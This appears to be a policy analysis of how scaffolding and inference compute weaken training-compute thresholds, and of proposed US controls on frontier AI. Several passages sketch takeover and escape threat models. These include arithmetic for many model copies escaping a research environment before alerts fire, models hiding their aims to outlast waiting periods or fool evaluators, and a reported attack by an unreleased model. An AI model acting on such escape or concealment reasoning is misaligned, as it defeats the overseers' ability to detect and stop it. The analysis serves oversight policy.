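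Testers call such scaffolding a harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to fit within what the model can read at once.

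| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made much more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

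Scaffolding can therefore make as large a difference as people might expect from a new generation of model, at lower cost and without changing the model's parameters. An authority that had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated the model.

But the adapter probably did not give Astra a new ability. OpenAI trains and sells its models with these memory features, so the Standard harness seems to have removed something the model normally has. OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from the record once it grew long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that saving the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's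 score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a test that suited its products, but ARC Prize later measured an effect of similar importance for Astra. Both settings were already on in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so users had a more capable system than the one that received the published score.

In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the world outside, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. Because 99.9% is nearly the highest possible score, nobody can use it to work out how much training compute would give the same gain as the better memory.

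### Why the law leaves inference out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined three regimes built around training compute: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary frontier-AI code. None attached a duty to inference. Ansari's September survey did not include SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which also set their thresholds in training compute.

The gap is smaller for models above the EU's threshold, because their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a good assessment would consider what the model could do with more inference. The developer of a model below the threshold has no such duty, even if it runs the model with 10,000 times the usual compute.

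Some researchers would count inference toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the total. They assume that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer let it use 1,000 times as much, they would treat the model as though it had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Ord's rule amounts to such a sum, with weights of 1 and 0.7.

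Ord himself doubts that a legal threshold that included inference would work. Existing thresholds pick out dangerous models, but this one would depend on how someone used the model. That is especially difficult for a training license, because when the developer applies, nobody knows how much inference its customers will buy in two years. The number of models that could be affected is another obstacle. Pistillo and Villalobos count hundreds trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and their figures imply that, in mathematics and programming, heavy inference could raise a model of that size to the level of one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

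As an alternative, Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training teaches them to use large amounts of inference. A licensing authority could apply this rule before training because the developer knows what post-training it plans. But leading developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would soon be the one that usually applied.

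### Safety margins and the advantage of large models

Supporters of thresholds can instead leave room for later gains. Heim and Koessler knew that enhancements could be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute when they proposed counting only pre-training. Their suggested margin of about ten would cover the lower end of that range. It would not cover scaffolding and heavy inference together. If scaffolding is worth a factor of s, and users increase inference by a factor of i, Ord's rule implies a margin of

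m = s × i^0.7

With s = 5 and i = 100, m is about 125. If the largest model that officials had judged manageable took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, they would have to set the threshold at 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size costs about $560,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler use. About 300 H100s could finish it in 90 days, in a building that satellites would be unlikely to identify. Davidson and his colleagues suspect that enhancements add less when combined, so 125 is probably too high, but even an m of 50 would require a great many developers to apply for licenses.

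Officials could use a smaller margin if they tested the reference model thoroughly. If they had judged it manageable even with the best available scaffolding and 100 times the usual inference, their judgment would already account for those gains, and the margin would have to cover only later discoveries. If they had tested the model briefly, with a simple harness, they would need the full margin. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a test is informative by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

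A margin can also apply to test results. Davidson and his colleagues recommend restricting a model when its abilities are still somewhat below the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts. Even at that rate, a model has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Another defense of thresholds is that larger models gain more from enhancements. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator, had difficulty learning to use them. If this holds generally, exempt models will fall further behind licensed ones as scaffolding improves, and training compute will still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

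This is a good reason to use compute to rank models, but it offers less protection against takeover, because an exempt model could become dangerous even if larger models improved more. And if larger models gain more, the models that officials have approved will change the most afterward.

AISI found that newer models get more out of extra tokens than older ones, but newer models are not always larger, as GPT-5 showed. The difference was also proportionally small. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model improved sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the most advanced models improved sevenfold.

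### Whether gains after training can be sudden

Heim and Koessler thought that better algorithms might weaken the link between training compute and risk "gradually rather than abruptly". If a licensed model's capabilities also grew gradually after training, officials could watch it improve and intervene before it became dangerous. But if these gains can be abrupt, a model that officials had rightly judged manageable could become dangerous within days, without a new training run that they could refuse to license.

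On AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on longer simulated attacks and found the same pattern up to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. Examiners could use this regular pattern to predict how a model would perform with a token budget too expensive to test.

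Performance rises smoothly with the number of tokens used, but a user who can pay for 20 times as many tokens can go from two-hour hacking tasks to 14-hour tasks on the same day. AISI says its operators needed no particular technical skill to get these gains. Ord imagines someone using 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks and "suddenly" getting the performance of a much larger model. This regularity gives warning only if someone has already tested, or reliably predicted, performance at the largest budget that anyone might use. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks, but estimates that tasks taking a person a week would need billions.

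A smooth average can also hide a jump on one long task. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. A model that completed each step 90% of the time and could not retry would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time, and at 99% per step it would finish 72% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but AISI has seen something similar. No model could complete one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A takeover would resemble a long task like this more than an average over hundreds of short ones.

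Gains from scaffolding are harder to predict than gains from inference. Two settings nearly tripled Sol's score, and the model's earlier results on that test gave no sign that they would. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in the games they could solve. Davidson and his colleagues note that some enhancements start to work only when a model is large enough, so old scaffolding could suddenly become useful with a new model.

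The newest models can build scaffolding for themselves. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played games. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and model moving patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. It built new tools for each game. Researchers used to take months to invent and publish better scaffolding, which gave others time to learn what it could do, but others don't get that time when a model writes its own during a task. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra had tried to break out of the environment where it ran this code, but a developer might first see the same skill applied to a harder target in a real incident.

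Many copies working at once could also escape before staff can respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to escape a research environment has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alert. If copies try one at a time and staff stop everything at the first alert, a copy escapes first a little over a quarter of the time. If 100 copies try simultaneously, at least one will succeed about 87% of the time, and the alert will almost certainly come too late to prevent it. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the 87% figure. The July agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so a developer cannot assume that its staff will decide when copies start to cooperate.

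The amount of computing available limits some of these gains. Ord cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a leading model can afterward run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference to be dangerous, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number 100 times more slowly. This lengthens L in the earlier inequality and gives people more time to react. At 100,000 times the normal inference, chips that could run a million copies can run only ten. A stolen or escaped copy would need just as much compute, and few places have enough. The companies able to increase inference this much therefore own huge data centers, which officials can find.

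That protection weakens as computing becomes cheaper. A developer can also get the same gain with less computation by training a new model on the old model's slow, careful answers, a process called distillation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, improved by repeating this cycle many times. A license could still cover distillation if it counted that computation toward the threshold.

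Scaffolding has no comparable limit, because it can make a model both more capable and cheaper to run, as Astra's scores show. Officials deciding whether to license a training run would therefore have to consider what the model could do with tools that nobody has written yet. If a developer's safety case held only with today's scaffolding, officials would have good reason to refuse the run, even if they expected most improvements to come slowly.

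## Controls placed later than the start of training

Most measures now under discussion in Washington would let a company start a large run and give someone the power to intervene later. That person would know more about the model than an official deciding on a license, and could take into account new scaffolding or greater use of computing power at inference. But the model would already exist, so people would have to notice the danger and act while stopping the model could still restore control.

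### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he outlined a broader law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

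1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they licensed, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
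4. A much more capable new model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The risk assessment and the power to block come closest to a training license, because they would apply from the first day of training. Unlike under a license, though, a run would go ahead unless officials blocked it, so an understaffed agency would let through runs that an understaffed licensing board would delay. Before pre-training, officials would have no model to test and would have to rely on the company's own assessment. Officials could use the power to block better before a large round of RL, or before staff began working with a model, because examiners could then test the model itself.

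Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That protects companies, but a training run that lasts a few weeks might finish before officials decide, unless they could suspend it in the meantime.

Embedded evaluators would let outsiders learn of a danger sooner, though the evaluators could not stop anything themselves. An evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the unauthorized internet access that one team noticed in May 2026 with the related security problem that other staff handled in July. But evaluators would see only what employees could see, so a model that fooled its developers would probably fool the evaluators too.

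Amodei wants the waiting period to last 60 to 90 days, which would allow more time for safety tests and security work, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a skeptical post that also reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety research.

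The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI development is going:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)

If AI systems could design and train a successor in 30 days (an invented figure), there would be about 12 generations a year without a wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow about eight, a 60-day wait four, and a 90-day wait three. If a model took 180 days to build, a 90-day wait would only reduce the rate from about two generations a year to 1.4. The rule would therefore slow development much more when it was fast, as a safeguard against sudden takeover should.

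Companies could get around the wait in several ways. It would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could improve its models in steps that each seemed too small to count. The previous model could continue doing research in the meantime. The rule would also allow the new model to do other work for the company, including hacking tests like the one in which the July attack began. A model that hid its aims could behave well for 90 days as easily as for 14.

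Amodei's fifth principle ties progress to safety standards. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would require deciding how to measure both capabilities and safeguards. InfoCom notes that OpenAI proposed a measure of capability a few hours after Amodei published his essay.

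### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose two principles for the industry. The first is to limit how far AI systems exceed human abilities, and companies could relax these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second is to require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor.

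To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity, the measure of how unsure a model is of the next token, alongside other tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had published the company's own scores eight days earlier. He gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss in the scaling laws. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he connects with particular scores:

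| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | new abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He also says OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. Any limit would therefore need a wide safety margin.

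For pre-training, a limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on FLOP. Better pre-training methods make a fixed FLOP threshold less effective, but they also lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would account for them. Developers measure loss throughout a run and could stop when the model reached the limit. Officials could write that limit into a training license.

Perplexity does not capture capability gains made after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly all the rest of OpenAI's progress up to late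 2025, including its reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with public parameters. He found that scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast among models of a fixed perplexity as among the best models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and companies that could no longer improve pre-training would probably put much more effort into RL, the stage in which a model learns to act.

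Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the floor in the scaling-law formula. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.6. A model that went from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of its avoidable loss, and so would a model that went from 0.7 to 0.65. Limits spaced evenly by loss would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability. Companies would have to set the limits closer together as models improved, without knowing how close.

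Companies also test on different text, and Microsoft's AI chief says their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If regulators limited these scores, a developer would have a reason to choose difficult text to make its model seem weaker. An outside authority could prevent this by testing every model on text that the authority keeps secret.

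The plan includes no such authority. It relies on developers to stop themselves and leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Pachocki proposed no first limit or date, though he suggested what companies might need before passing it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is a good argument for making the limits law.

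### Emergency orders and court orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for RL and fine-tuning. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of these models in an emergency. This power would therefore extend to training runs in progress and to unreleased models.

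According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary would have to find in writing that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by evading its developer's control. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, without notice if the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

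These rules suit dangers that people can see. If a system hid its aims, the Secretary would have little evidence to cite in a written finding. Even the July attack might not have qualified, because the Secretary would have had to argue that a break-in at a software platform was about to lead to harm on that scale.

The bill would also have the Department of Commerce license outside organizations to assess the largest developers. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If people had only two days to regain control, an organization that used the full 72 hours would report too late. By comparison, OpenAI took less than three hours to end the September run by hand. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an assessor, so a smaller company with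 very efficient methods would be exempt.

Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. The bill directs them to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. In a few years, better methods could let a developer train a dangerous system with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could not issue an order under the bill that covered it.

Anthropic's draft bill has a similar trigger but a slower procedure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the confidential draft in October and that a company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies". According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale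 as in the FRONTIER Act. But the Department of Commerce would first have to persuade a judge. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) credits the draft with a test that courts could enforce, but thinks its value will depend on the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court.

As reported, the draft would not let anyone stop a training run. It is much weaker than Amodei's proposal six weeks later, which would let officials block training over an unacceptable risk without having to show that disaster was close.

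### Tests and access before release

The 2025 bill backed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have federal testers examine models before release if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Senator Mark Warner's bill on access before release would also apply at this stage.

The testers would have the best evidence of anyone discussed here, since they could study a finished model for as long as the law allowed. They could take their time because the public would not yet be using it. But the main model in the July attack was unreleased, so neither a test nor a right of access at release would have prevented what it did. A company could also avoid the rule by keeping its best model for its own research.

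### Where each control would act

In this table, "yes" means that a control could prevent or stop the danger if it worked as intended. The two license rows assume that officials approved the run, because a refusal would prevent all five dangers from that model.

| Control | Pre-training | RL | Internal deployment | Self-improvement | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License for pre-training only | yes | no | through conditions | only successors that need a large run | no |
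| License that also counts RL | yes | yes | through conditions | only successors above the threshold | no |
| Amodei's risk assessments and power to block | partly, with no model to test | yes | yes | partly | only by blocking release |
| Embedded evaluators | warning only | warning only | warning only | warning only | no |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | no | no | one use only | slows it | no |
| Perplexity limit | yes, if companies comply | no | no | better pre-training only | no |
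| FRONTIER Act emergency order | visible danger only | visible danger only | visible danger only | visible danger only | visible danger only |
| Anthropic's draft bill | no | no | visible danger only | visible danger only | visible danger only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal and Warner bills | no | no | no | no | only by testing or examining the model first |

Amodei's proposed power to block is the best complement to a training license because it covers internal deployment, which a license can affect only through its conditions. A small change would make it more reliable. If the law barred developers from starting a large round of RL, or first using a new model internally, until officials had examined the test results, a slow agency would delay the work instead of failing to review it in time. This would amount to a license at each of those points, with a real model as evidence, but it would not protect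 against a danger that arose during pre-training.

None of these controls deals well with danger after release. An emergency order could make a company switch off its online service, but nobody could recall a model once the company had published its parameters. For those models, a government would have to act before publication.

### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let development go too fast, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The calculation above supports his view of the waiting periods. If developers now produce one or two generations a year, a rule that allows three or four would let progress double or more. But his claim about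 the whole plan is too broad if officials would actually use the power to block training, since they could refuse to let a generation begin.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that officials can judge how dangerous a model may become. They warn that government approval could turn into "safety-washing". The warning applies most to tests whose results a model could manipulate, and less to the waiting period, which would delay every covered model whatever the tests found. Casar argues that slowing development is not enough and wants a ban instead.

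Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He notes that its lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, the October draft, which would override certain state laws and limit the government's power to block models. He suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and asking whether Anthropic supports it. State laws would be a good test, because Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, while the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

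Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan goes too far. According to Freedom Bunker, he said the plan depends entirely on a regulator and Amodei doesn't say how to keep that regulator honest. He also thinks rules for the largest companies would let them write the law and shut out competitors. His first objection is stronger against a training license, because officials would decide on every large run. Of the measures here, the FRONTIER Act addresses that objection best, because its orders expire and the Secretary must justify them. But those protections might also delay action until it is too late to stop a sudden takeover.

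President Trump has argued for lighter rules because strict ones could slow American companies and let China catch up. Stanton quotes Amodei's reply, which is to combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips, a ban on Chinese remote access to data centers and stronger protection for model weights. If those measures worked, companies would have more time for any of the delays he proposes. If they failed, a 90-day wait would use up a significant part of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months.

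Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything they pass, so they would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to work with them after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.
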